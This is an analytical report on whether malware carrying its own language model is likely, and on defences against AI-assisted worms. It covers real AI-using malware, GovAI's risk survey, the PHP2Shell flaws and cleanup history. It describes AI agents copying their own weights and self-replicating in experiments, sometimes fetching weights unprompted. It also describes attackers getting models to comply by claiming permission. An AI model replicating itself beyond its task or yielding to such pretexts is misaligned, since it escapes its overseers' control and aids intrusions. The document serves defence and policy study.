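Attackers already use language models to break into computers, but they run the models on other people's servers or use them to write code before an attack. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have reported a worm that ran its own model outside a laboratory. Most attackers would gain little by building one. It would mainly suit those who want malware that can adapt to unfamiliar machines and work without a server, and few criminals or states need both.

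### Malware that consults a model

The first malware known to query a language model during an attack was LameHug, which Ukraine's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-UA) described on 17 July 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*, the attackers emailed it to Ukrainian government bodies, pretending to write for a ministry. Once somebody opened the attachment, the malware used a model to generate commands for surveying the computer and stealing data. CERT-UA linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Russia's special services control.

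MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, notes that the malware used models hosted by Hugging Face, a company that stores and runs open models. The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which is open-weight and takes up about 16 GB at 4 bits per weight. The attackers could therefore have run it on their own server, or even sent it to a well-equipped PC, but they chose to rely on a company that could cut them off. LameHug also didn't spread by itself, so its operators had to send it to each victim.

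PROMPTFLUX came closer to being a worm, because it tried to copy itself to USB drives and shared network folders. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (5 November 2025) reported a shift over the previous year towards malware that, like PROMPTFLUX, changes its behaviour while it runs. PROMPTFLUX used Google's Gemini only to rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it, not to work out how to get into the next machine. Digital Watch's *Google flags adaptive malware that rewrites itself with AI* describes the program as experimental, and Google could cut off its access to Gemini.

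Another program partly avoids that weakness. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (September 2026) described CLOSEDQUORUM, which consults DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before choosing what to do next and can continue if it loses one of them. The companies behind these models are in China, France and the United States, so cutting the malware off completely would take action in three countries. This design gives an attacker some of the independence of a self-contained worm without the malware having to carry any model weights.

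One apparent exception was a university project. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced PromptLock, the program that used a local copy of gpt-oss-20B, as the first known AI-powered ransomware. Researchers at New York University then recognised it as their own prototype, which they had uploaded to a malware-scanning website during testing. No criminal had used it, and it was not a worm.

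The most successful new worm of 2025 did not carry a model. Shai-Hulud, which several security companies reported in mid-September, spread through npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. It searched developers' computers for passwords and access keys, then used any npm keys it found to add itself to the packages those developers maintained. People who installed the packages infected their own machines. The worm got into more than 500 packages, and a second version followed in November. It could spread with one fixed script, without improvising, because every npm package works in much the same way.

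No one has reported a worm that runs its own model, but this is only weak evidence that none exists. A large outbreak would be hard to miss because of the size of the files and the load on the infected machines. A small one inside a single company might go unrecognised, or the victim might keep it quiet. But people who follow the subject were still describing such worms as a future danger in the autumn. On 13 October, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns* that worms built on small models "may soon" be able to spread across household devices.

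### Attackers who steal access to better models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives a much fuller account of how attackers use AI, covering operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Claude, mostly through software that let it run commands and manage other agents, and none of them built a worm that carried a model.

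Several attackers did not pay for Claude. A French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 organisations, including political parties and media outlets in Europe, and got inside at least 14 of them. The hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the passwords that let software use a paid model. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it, took an API key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. A Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI company's testing system into revealing its keys, then tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days.

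According to Anthropic, an attacker who steals an API key can sell it, run attacks at the owner's expense, and hide behind the owner's name. A worm that captures a GPU provides roughly the same benefits, but it also has to install a model that fits on the machine and keep it running. A stolen key gives immediate access to a far better model. It stops working when the owner notices, but thieves who collect many keys can switch to another.

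Attackers can also make malware adaptable without putting a model inside it. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents rebuilt and retested the malware until it went undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, most in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its agents worked on the attackers' side, where they could use a strong model and test the malware against many security products. This would be harder for a self-contained worm, since each copy has access only to the machine and network it is on.

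People kept some decisions even in the most automated operations. One ShinyHunters affiliate used AI agents for nearly all of the work of obtaining more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' cloud accounts in about 34 hours. Across the cases, people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money. If a worm spreads on its own, its owner no longer chooses the targets.

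These cases are not a fair sample, because Anthropic selected the most notable ones and can only observe people who use Claude. It would not see an attacker running an open-weight model in private. Google's evidence supports the same conclusion, though. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, reports that attackers were getting more done in reconnaissance, deceiving people and developing malware, all of which can happen before the malware reaches a victim. Cheek (2026), in *Autonomous AI worms mark a new era of adaptive cyberattacks*, wrote that the AI worm was "a confirmation" and not a breakthrough. The incidents so far show that attackers want to use AI, but attackers have shown little interest in having their malware carry a model.

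### What carrying a model would add

An attacker who wants malware to spread by itself has four main options.

| Approach | What has to spread | Can it adapt to unfamiliar hosts? | What defenders can take away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional worm written with AI's help | A small program | Only in ways its author planned | The flaw it uses, by patching |
| Worm that consults a commercial model | A small program | Yes, with a very capable model | The account or stolen key |
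| Worm that consults a model on the attacker's server | A small program | Yes, with any open-weight model | The server |
| Worm that carries its model | Gigabytes, on at least some hosts | Yes, with a model its hosts can run | Nothing central, so they must clean the infected machines |

A conventional worm like Slammer needs no server, and each new infection costs its author nothing, so it already has two of the advantages that people attribute to a worm that carries a model. The negligible marginal cost that Guan and colleagues emphasise is therefore an advantage over renting GPUs, but not over a conventional worm. A worm that carries a model can also adapt to unfamiliar hosts, which is an advantage over Slammer, but a worm that consults a model on a server can do that too, probably better. An attacker gets all three advantages only if the worm carries its own model.

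An attacker whose worm carries its own model loses speed and control. A conventional worm can try another machine in a fraction of a second, while one that relies on a model may need hours. An attacker who keeps the model on a server can watch what it does, correct its mistakes, tell it to avoid a particular country, or replace it with a better model in an afternoon. Replacing a 13 GB model inside a worm means sending the new one to every host that runs it. The attacker could still build in a way to send the worm orders, but investigators could try to trace or block them, and the worm would lose part of the independence that justified carrying the model.

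That independence matters more the longer an attack lasts. Anthropic describes intrusions that took two or three hours. Nobody is likely to find and seize a server in that time, so an attacker who works that quickly has little reason to avoid using one. A server is a more serious weakness for a worm meant to spread for months, because investigators have time to trace the server and get it shut down.

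**Criminals** usually want money, which makes it hard for them to cut their links with the malware. Those who threaten to publish stolen data need the infected machines to send it somewhere, and those who demand a ransom have to negotiate. An indiscriminate worm makes negotiation harder because it produces thousands of small victims instead of a few rich ones. A language model could negotiate with them, but it could run on the criminal's own server rather than on the infected machines.

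The results of earlier worms are also discouraging for criminals. Halstead and Righetti report that the Bitcoin addresses linked to WannaCry received only about $250,000, whereas North Korean hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in a targeted attack. Conficker, a worm that infected about 10 million machines from 2008, attracted so much attention that the gang behind it never used it for a major attack. Russia rarely prosecutes its cybercriminals, but it arrested members of DarkSide after the group's attack on an American fuel pipeline caused a diplomatic incident. Criminals therefore have good reason to want malware they can stop.

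The most likely exceptions are criminals who want as many machines as possible for as long as possible, such as those who run and rent out networks like Kimwolf. They would benefit from a worm that finds new ways in after each fix, and they could use captured GPUs instead of renting them. But they still need to send commands to the machines to sell their services.

**States** have money for servers and skilled people to steer an attack, so they gain less than anyone from free computing power. Spies also want to stay unnoticed, which is difficult with a model that fills a machine's memory. Carrying a model would help most on a network with no internet connection, where the malware could not get instructions from outside. The Stuxnet worm, which the United States and Israel used to damage Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had to work on such a network.

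However, a state might prefer fixed code for an attack of that kind. Stuxnet's developers tested it on mock centrifuges, as part of an operation that cost an estimated $1–2 billion. Developers could rely less on such tests with a model, which may do something different each time, and an isolated industrial network may not have a suitable GPU to run one. The malware could also damage the state that released it. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but the worm hit Russian companies as well. A state at war might accept that risk, and North Korea has less to fear than most because little of its own infrastructure is online.

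**Vandals**, who want to cause disruption, make a political point or prove their skill, have the strongest reasons to put a model inside a worm. They may not need any contact with the worm after releasing it, they can't afford thousands of GPUs, and a server in their name could lead the police to them. But they are also the least able to build such a worm. In the early 2000s a lone hacker could write a famous worm quickly; Halstead and Righetti cite estimates of two person-weeks for ILOVEYOU and two person-months for Sasser. An AI worm needs a working harness, a suitable model and a way to install both on unfamiliar machines, all of which gave professional researchers trouble in 2026.

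That obstacle would shrink if someone published a finished worm for others to adapt, as Mirai's creators did. AI coding tools could also help a vandal build the harness, but they could just as well help write a conventional worm, which would be easier to test and would spread much faster. A vandal who wanted headlines would probably choose the conventional worm.

### GovAI's estimate of the damage

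Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), studied how much damage conventional worms that destroy or encrypt data might do if AI helped many more people develop "elite exploits". An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. To count as elite, it must work without the victim doing anything, let the attacker run any code remotely, give the attacker at least an administrator's powers, and work on more than 10 million systems.

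They regard these exploits as the bottleneck mainly because of what happened in 2017. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed an exploit called EternalBlue, reportedly after almost a year of work, and used it in secret for at least five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017. Two worms then used it, WannaCry four weeks later and NotPetya in June. These are the only major worms since 2009 in the data that Halstead and Righetti use. Before the leak, even North Korea and Russia either lacked such an exploit or preferred to save theirs for spying.

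Prices suggest that lone hackers cannot produce elite exploits. Brokers pay between $1 million and $7 million for one, while software that encrypts a victim's files sells for about $1,000. If lone hackers could produce them, tens of thousands of potential sellers would soon drive the price down.

The evidence is persuasive but thin, because much of it comes from one leak. It also suggests that the rest of a worm is harder to make than one would guess from the prices. EternalBlue was free to everyone for several weeks before most people had patched their machines, yet no lone hacker released anything as damaging as WannaCry. Even WannaCry, which North Korea made, contained numerous errors. NotPetya could infect patched machines by collecting passwords from the memory of computers it had already reached, so part of its success did not depend on an elite exploit.

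To estimate the risk, Halstead and Righetti divide possible attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class they estimate capability, the chance that an attacker could make such a worm, and willingness, the chance that at least one attacker in the class would release it if able. They then calculate:

chance of an attack by one class in a year = capability × willingness

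expected damage = chance of an attack by any class × damage from one attack

Expected damage is an average over good and bad years. For example, a 20% chance each year of an attack that costs $10 billion gives an expected damage of $2 billion a year. The table shows the survey's median answers, first for experts and then for superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

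| Type of attacker | Willing to release a worm | Able to develop elite exploits | Able to do the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 90% / 99% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% |
| Individual professional | 85% / 99% | 0% / 0.5% | 0% / 7% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 60% / 90% | 1% / 25% | 5% / 50% |
| Team of 100 state-level hackers | 57% / 18% | 27% / 70% | 55% / 95% |
| Team of 1,000 state-level hackers | 35% / 5% | 94% / 95% | 98% / 99% |

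The people most willing to release a worm are the least able to make one. For the most capable states, the superforecasters' figures give a chance of about 4.7% a year (0.05 × 0.95 × 0.99). For individual professionals it is close to zero, although at least one of them would almost certainly be willing. AI would be dangerous if it gave individual professionals the abilities of the most capable states.

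The GovAI estimate assumes that this has happened. Under its "Elite Exploit Uplift" condition, a study finds that a quarter of moderately skilled hackers can develop elite exploits with AI in three months of full-time work. The estimate also assumes that anyone can download the AI model and that it has no safeguards. Expected damage from the first major worm then rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Historical damage has averaged about $1 billion a year since 2009, nearly all of it from NotPetya.

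The method may understate the danger from large groups. It treats everyone in a class as equally capable, but survey respondents thought there were between 10,000 and 100,000 individual professional hackers. A quarter of them would be 2,500 to 25,000 people, and only one would need to be able to build the rest of the worm and want to release it. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, it might have been better to include the number of attackers separately.

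### The survey, and what has changed since

The Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts in cybersecurity and AI answered it, two of them in a shorter form. The figures in the table above come from a second round in December 2025 and January 2026, which 13 superforecasters but only 4 experts answered. With so few experts, one person changing their answer could move a median a long way. The organisers chose experts who were easy to reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report.

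In the first round, participants also answered direct questions about 2026. The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage at 41% if the condition were met, about 3.5 times the chance without it. The median superforecaster put it at 15%, three times the chance without it. The experts' median forecast for total damage from all such worms that year rose from $15 billion without the condition to $67 billion with it, and the superforecasters' rose from $10 billion to $33 billion.

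Halstead and Righetti find the starting figures of $15 billion and $10 billion implausible because they are about ten times the historical average. The agreement that the condition would multiply the risk by about three to five is more useful than the dollar amounts. But that multiplier is still a judgement about a hypothetical situation, and nobody can check it if the condition is not met in time.

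Most respondents expected less risk from such a model if the developer kept the weights private and added safeguards, or gave trusted defenders four months' access before publishing the weights. They disagreed widely about how much either measure would help. Several thought four months was too short to find and fix enough flaws.

The survey predates Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026. Until then, AI models had been much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced them 181 times for the same set. None of the Mythos exploits that Halstead and Righetti discuss met all four of their criteria, and experts with large computing budgets had run the tests. Halstead and Righetti still think a freely available Mythos-level model without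 safeguards might satisfy their condition.

Respondents had expected that to take years. The report's summary gives median forecasts of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, while a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. Both pairs of dates now look too late. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four to ten months, depending on the test. If the same lag applies to writing exploits, an open-weight model could match the April preview by early 2027. Moderately skilled people are already getting results with weaker models. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that used Claude to find more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a month. Few if any of those flaws would be elite by GovAI's definition, but the gap between students and state hackers is narrowing.

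### Does the study apply to a worm that carries a model?

Halstead and Righetti's estimate of billions of dollars a year in damage is for ordinary worms that people release after using AI to develop the exploit. Such a worm could be as small and fast as WannaCry. The study excludes worms that can act as agents and change their own code after release, so its figure doesn't measure the expected damage from worms that carry a model.

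The study weakens the case for carrying a model. If an elite exploit works on 10 million systems, the worm doesn't need to study each one. A slow worm would also waste the exploit's advantage, which is greatest before people install the patch. Halstead and Righetti think users of popular software now install about 90% of patches within two weeks to three months. A worm that doubled every three days would still be small when many of its targets had been patched.

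However, the study leaves open whether a worm needs an elite exploit to do great harm. Halstead and Righetti list agentic worms that change their code after release as one possible alternative, and say that these might become dangerous at a lower level of AI capability. A worm that can exploit many flaws does not need one that works everywhere. A hundred flaws that each affected a different 100,000 machines would together reach 10 million. This would matter because the survey suggests that many people would be willing to release a worm once they no longer needed an elite exploit.

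But a worm can use a hundred flaws without carrying a model. An AI could write the exploits in advance and the worm's author could pack them all into a conventional worm, which is another of the alternatives in the study. The advantage of carrying a model would be that the worm could respond to mistakes peculiar to one network, such as an administrator's password left in a shared file, which nobody can prepare for in advance. The Toronto worm exploited weaknesses of this kind. They are common, but each usually leads to a few machines or one organisation, not to millions of computers at once.

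A worm that could discover elite exploits as it spread would be much more dangerous than either kind. It would need to run a model at least as good as Mythos on the machines it infected, but models that capable are far too large for most of those machines. For now, an attacker with such a model would do better to keep it on a server, use it to find the exploit there, and release a small worm without a model.

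## What would detect it, slow it or remove it?

Most defences against ordinary malware should also slow an AI worm, though nobody seems to have published a test of this. Fixing common weaknesses and dividing networks look most useful, because they limit what a worm can reach however well it reasons. Detection should work fairly well in companies that monitor their networks and badly in homes. Removal has the poorest record, since past clean-ups left machines infected for years.

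### Fewer ways in

Patching one flaw does not stop an AI worm as it would a fixed one, but it still removes some of the worm's targets.

Suppose that 40% of the machines on a network have an unpatched flaw, 30% have a default password and 20% have a badly configured service, and that these weaknesses occur independently. A fixed worm that exploits only the flaw can infect 40% of the machines. An AI worm that can exploit all three weaknesses can infect 66%:

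1 − (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.664

If everyone installs the patch, the fixed worm has no targets left, while the AI worm can still infect 44% of the machines. More of the AI worm's attempts fail, though, so its infection rate falls by a third. Suppose its infections would double every three days if nobody cleaned the infected machines. If owners clean them after ten days on average, infections double every 5.3 days, and the patch alone lengthens that to 13 days. If owners also replace the default passwords, only 20% of the machines remain vulnerable and the outbreak dies out, even if nobody fixes the badly configured service.

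This example is too hopeful because real weaknesses are not independent. People who leave a default password unchanged probably also neglect patches, so the machines that remain vulnerable often have several weaknesses each. Guan and colleagues suggest that organisations use AI to find their own weaknesses before attackers do, and that researchers could adapt the Toronto worm to find and patch them. They add that finding a weakness helps little unless somebody can test and install the fix quickly. Removing unneeded software also gives a worm less to attack.

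Replacing default passwords would have stopped the original Mirai, but it would do less against its successors, because changing a password does not protect a device that doesn't require one. Security Boulevard's *What's On the Tube Or Rather in the Tube* quotes the security company Synthient, whose research on Kimwolf found that 67% of Android devices required no login and that around six million internet addresses were vulnerable.

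Dividing a network limits the damage from weaknesses that nobody has fixed. Suppose a company has office machines and factory machines, and each infected machine infects on average 0.6 others of its own kind and 0.5 of the other kind. Neither group could sustain an outbreak alone, but together each infection leads to 1.1 more and the worm spreads. A firewall that reduces infections between the groups from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the total to 0.7, and the outbreak dies out. Matsuoka gives a similar example, also with assumed numbers, for AI agents that pass hostile instructions to one another. Isolation, together with measures that stop the instructions from persisting, reduces the growth factor per generation from 1.092 to 0.381.

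The Toronto worm was tested on a network where every machine could reach every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. They recommend dividing networks into small segments and checking identity and permission for every request, even from inside the network. This should hinder an AI worm more than one that follows a fixed program, because a copy on a weak device needs to reach a captured GPU to run its model, as well as reach its next victim. In a segment with no GPU and no open route out, that copy would have no model to use.

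### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language behind some 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers found several bugs in it in 2024 but left them unpatched because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 Calif, the company that built WeWorm, used AI to help develop working exploits. Two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

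Calif reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and the foundation spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before releasing them publicly on 21 October. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects reports that exploits leaked before the release, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first known attempt to 17 October. Whittaker thinks the early attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves, but he judges that the flaws largely stayed secret until the release.

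Attackers reacted to the announcement almost at once. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before it, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and millions by the following day (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Banks and airlines in Japan took services offline as a precaution.

SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found that the feared wave of break-ins had not happened by the afternoon of 26 October, and that no successful attack on a real organisation had been publicly reported. One researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks, all on decoy servers that he had set up in a way that favoured the attacker. The security company Palo Alto Networks had linked a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws, but withdrew the claim when it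 could not confirm how the attackers got in.

It is hard to say how much patching helped. The flaws were difficult to exploit, and a vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said the planners had expected attackers to move much faster. Whittaker concludes that early coordination worked and that people also got lucky. The luck may not last. The security company Trail of Bits says it has an unpublished exploit that works on standard server set-ups and gives full control of the machine, which would come close to GovAI's definition of an elite exploit.

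Many servers will also stay vulnerable. According to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, PHP versions 8.1 and older get no official fix. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a related flaw a month after the patches. Whittaker adds that the PHP Foundation receives more and more bug reports but has about the same number of contributors. Finding flaws faster with AI does not help much if too few people are available to fix them.

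By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. That is hard to answer, because when an emergency patch succeeds, the aftermath looks much like that of a false alarm.

In this case, many attackers had an exploit that might work on one server, but an outbreak needs one that works across many different set-ups. A language model might help a worm spread by adjusting its attack to each server. A small model probably couldn't do so yet, since the Toronto worm failed mostly by writing faulty code, and many human attackers failed to exploit the flaws in these servers.

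### Noticing the footprint

An AI worm's size should help defenders detect it. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU use, new programs that serve a model, and network scanning as signs of a self-replicating agent. A worm that shares a few GPUs among many hosts would also produce steady queries between machines.

They also explain why these signs are hard to use. Their agents moved the 119 GB of weights in four ways and put the copies in different folders with different start-up scripts. That variety would defeat a security rule that looks for a particular program or file name, but not one that measures how much data passes between two machines, because the weights are the same size whichever program sends them.

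The Toronto worm left more specific traces. Its copies reported back through unusual network ports, added their own login keys to machines and tried the same stolen passwords on one host after another. Guan and colleagues warn that a criminal's worm could use its administrator rights to clean the logs or imitate normal traffic. But a worm with full control of one computer can only erase the records on that computer, so records kept on a separate, well-protected machine would survive.

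Where people work with AI, a busy GPU or a large transfer is not suspicious by itself. A data centre that schedules and bills every job can still look for work that nobody ordered by comparing the load with the bookings, but nobody keeps such records for a researcher's own workstation.

The steady queries look more promising for detection. A security camera normally contacts its owner's phone, its maker's servers and perhaps a video recorder. If it starts exchanging text with a GPU server hundreds of times a day, an administrator who has listed its normal contacts can spot the change without understanding the messages. This works best for simple devices with predictable network traffic, which are also the devices where malware most needs a model running on another machine.

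Few households have an administrator, and the malware could be easy to miss there. A 13 GB model is about the size of two hours of high-quality video. When a model runs across several TV boxes, each box passes on only a few kilobytes per token. At the 0.39 tokens per second that Zhou and Freeman measured, this would be far less traffic than a video call. The owner might notice that the TV had become slow, but would probably blame a cheap box.

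### Who could cut it off

Some companies could interfere with a worm without finding every infected machine. How much they could do depends on where the worm gets its model.

**Sites that host open weights** could remove a file or block suspicious downloads. In a minority of Palisade's successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine, although nobody had suggested this. Claude Opus 4.6 did it most often. Blocking such downloads would slow only a worm that relied on them. The site can't recall copies already downloaded, and removing a popular model would affect far more legitimate users than attackers.

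**Hosted-model providers** can close the account a worm uses to access their models, but they can't cut off a worm that runs open weights. They also train their models to refuse, which is less reliable. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* found that attackers mostly just told the model they had permission, and it complied. One attacker who met resistance switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task. Providers may still catch the author of a self-contained worm during development if the author uses a commercial model to write it.

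**Network operators** can act against any worm, whatever model it uses. An internet provider can block traffic to a known control server, filter a type of connection that a worm exploits, or disconnect an infected customer. But encryption hides the content of most traffic, so the provider usually sees only which machines are communicating and how much they send. It can't see a worm move from a TV box to a laptop in the same home. An operator can protect only its own customers, so stopping a worldwide outbreak would require thousands of operators to act.

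### What Conficker and Mirai left behind

Conficker began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, a month after Microsoft released a patch. Every day, each infected computer calculated a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions. The gang behind the worm needed to register only one of those addresses to send instructions. Security researchers worked out the formula and registered the addresses first. When a later version produced 50,000 addresses a day, a coalition of companies and address registries blocked those too. This largely cut the gang off from its worm. It also let the defenders count the infected machines, which kept contacting addresses the defenders now controlled.

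Cutting off the gang did not clean the computers. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later. If about 10 million were infected at the start, the number halved about every 22 months. National centres that helped people clean their computers had no visible effect on how fast infections declined. Infections disappeared more slowly than people replaced Windows XP, the old operating system that many of the machines ran.

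Mirai was easier to remove, because a restart erased it. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) tested what an internet provider could do for infected customers. The provider quarantined some of them, so that they could reach little except a page explaining the problem. Within 14 days, 92% of those infections were gone. Among customers who got no message, 58 to 74% of infections disappeared anyway, presumably in many cases because somebody unplugged the device. Sending only emails made no measurable difference.

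These figures can be roughly compared with the speed of an AI worm. If infections are cleaned up at a steady rate, 92% in 14 days means an average of 5.5 days per infection, and 58 to 74% means 10 to 16 days. A worm that would double every three days without cleaning dies out only if cleaning takes less than 4.3 days on average, so even quarantine would be slightly too slow. If the worm would double every week, the limit is about ten days and quarantine would end the outbreak. Both calculations leave out the time the provider needs to notice an infection, which could easily be longer than the cleaning time.

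An AI worm that stored its model in a device's permanent storage would survive a restart, so fewer infections would disappear by accident. If it kept everything in memory, as Mirai did, it would have to download gigabytes again after each restart. That would be a handicap on a slow connection, though not for a copy that contained only the harness, without the model.

The clean-up of Conficker depended on the worm's need to fetch instructions. A worm without a central server is harder to stop, because defenders have no address to take over and no easy way to count its hosts. Still, in 2014, police and security companies disrupted GameOver Zeus, a criminal network whose infected machines passed instructions directly to one another. They did this by feeding the machines false information about their neighbours. Defenders could also cripple a worm of the Toronto type by cleaning its few GPU machines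 first, at least until it captured another.

A device can be reinfected after it is cleaned. According to Security Boulevard, Kimwolf found and exploited new devices within minutes of their joining a home network, and some devices left the factory with unwanted software already installed. *The invisible warzone* describes several networks of infected machines that compete for the same TV boxes through the same open connection. Cleaning a box without closing that connection may only let another network infect it.

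Çetin and colleagues, however, found that only 5% of the customers who had removed Mirai were infected again in the next five months, even though vulnerable devices in the laboratory caught it again within minutes. The researchers could not explain the difference, so reinfection may not be as rare with another worm.

Authorities sometimes clean machines without waiting for the owners. In January 2024 the US Department of Justice announced that the FBI, with a court's permission, had deleted malware from hundreds of American routers that Chinese state hackers were using. The FBI also changed settings to block reinfection, but restarting a router undid them. Many of the routers were so old that their makers no longer supplied updates, so the lasting solution was to replace them.

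Mirai remained in use after its creators, who had published its code, pleaded guilty in 2017. *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mirai operators were among those trying to exploit the PHP flaws, ten years after the original outbreak. If someone published the code of a working AI worm, arresting its author would probably do just as little to stop it.

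### Rules for connected devices

Governments have begun to require manufacturers to sell devices that are harder to infect. Since April 2024, the United Kingdom has banned default passwords that are the same on every device or easy to guess, and manufacturers must state how long they will provide security updates. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further and covers most products with digital components, including software. It came into force in December 2024, but its duties start in stages:

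| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report a flaw that attackers are exploiting within 24 hours of learning of it |
| 11 December 2027 | New products must have secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and manufacturers must provide security updates, usually for at least five years |

Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The rules address the right problem, since a TV box that accepts commands without a login could hardly meet the requirement for secure default settings. Automatic updates would also help owners who never think about security.

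The law will not help much before the end of the decade, however. As of December 2026 only the reporting duty applies, and the design rules will not cover devices on the market before December 2027 unless the manufacturer substantially changes them. People keep TV boxes and routers for years. Enforcement will be hardest for the cheap, off-brand boxes that Kimwolf infected, because a seller outside Europe can disappear and return under another name. The Act also makes importers and distributors responsible, so authorities can pursue them instead, but it can't stop an insecure box in Brazil or India from attacking one in Germany.

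### The dispute over open weights

Governments could also try to limit the models available to worms. Those who favour restrictions argue that publishing weights is irreversible, because a company can improve the safeguards of a hosted model at any time but not those of a model that criminals already have. Guan and colleagues, who do not call for a ban, point out that the usual forms of regulation are poorly suited to this threat, since no single company controls the model, the hardware and the harness.

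Defenders of open weights reply that the same models help people protect themselves. A hospital can search its own systems for flaws without sending confidential details to an AI company, and independent researchers can study a model that nobody else can change or withdraw. The Toronto team needed an open-weight model to show that the threat was real. Restrictions could also leave a few companies in control of a technology that everyone depends on. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended monitoring the risks of open weights rather than restricting the weights, because it found too little evidence at the time to justify limits.

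Restricting small models seems unlikely to prevent a basic AI worm, though it could slow improvements. Qwen3.6-27B has already broken into test machines and copied itself, and no new law can remove it from the computers that already hold it. A ban in one country would also do little while developers elsewhere kept publishing small models.

There is more reason for caution with future open-weight models that can find and exploit serious flaws as well as Claude Mythos can, mainly because people could use them to write conventional worms. A developer could test such a model with a good harness before release, as Guan and colleagues recommend, and give defenders access first. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.4, which shows that some delay is possible without a law, but a delay helps only if people use the time to fix their software.
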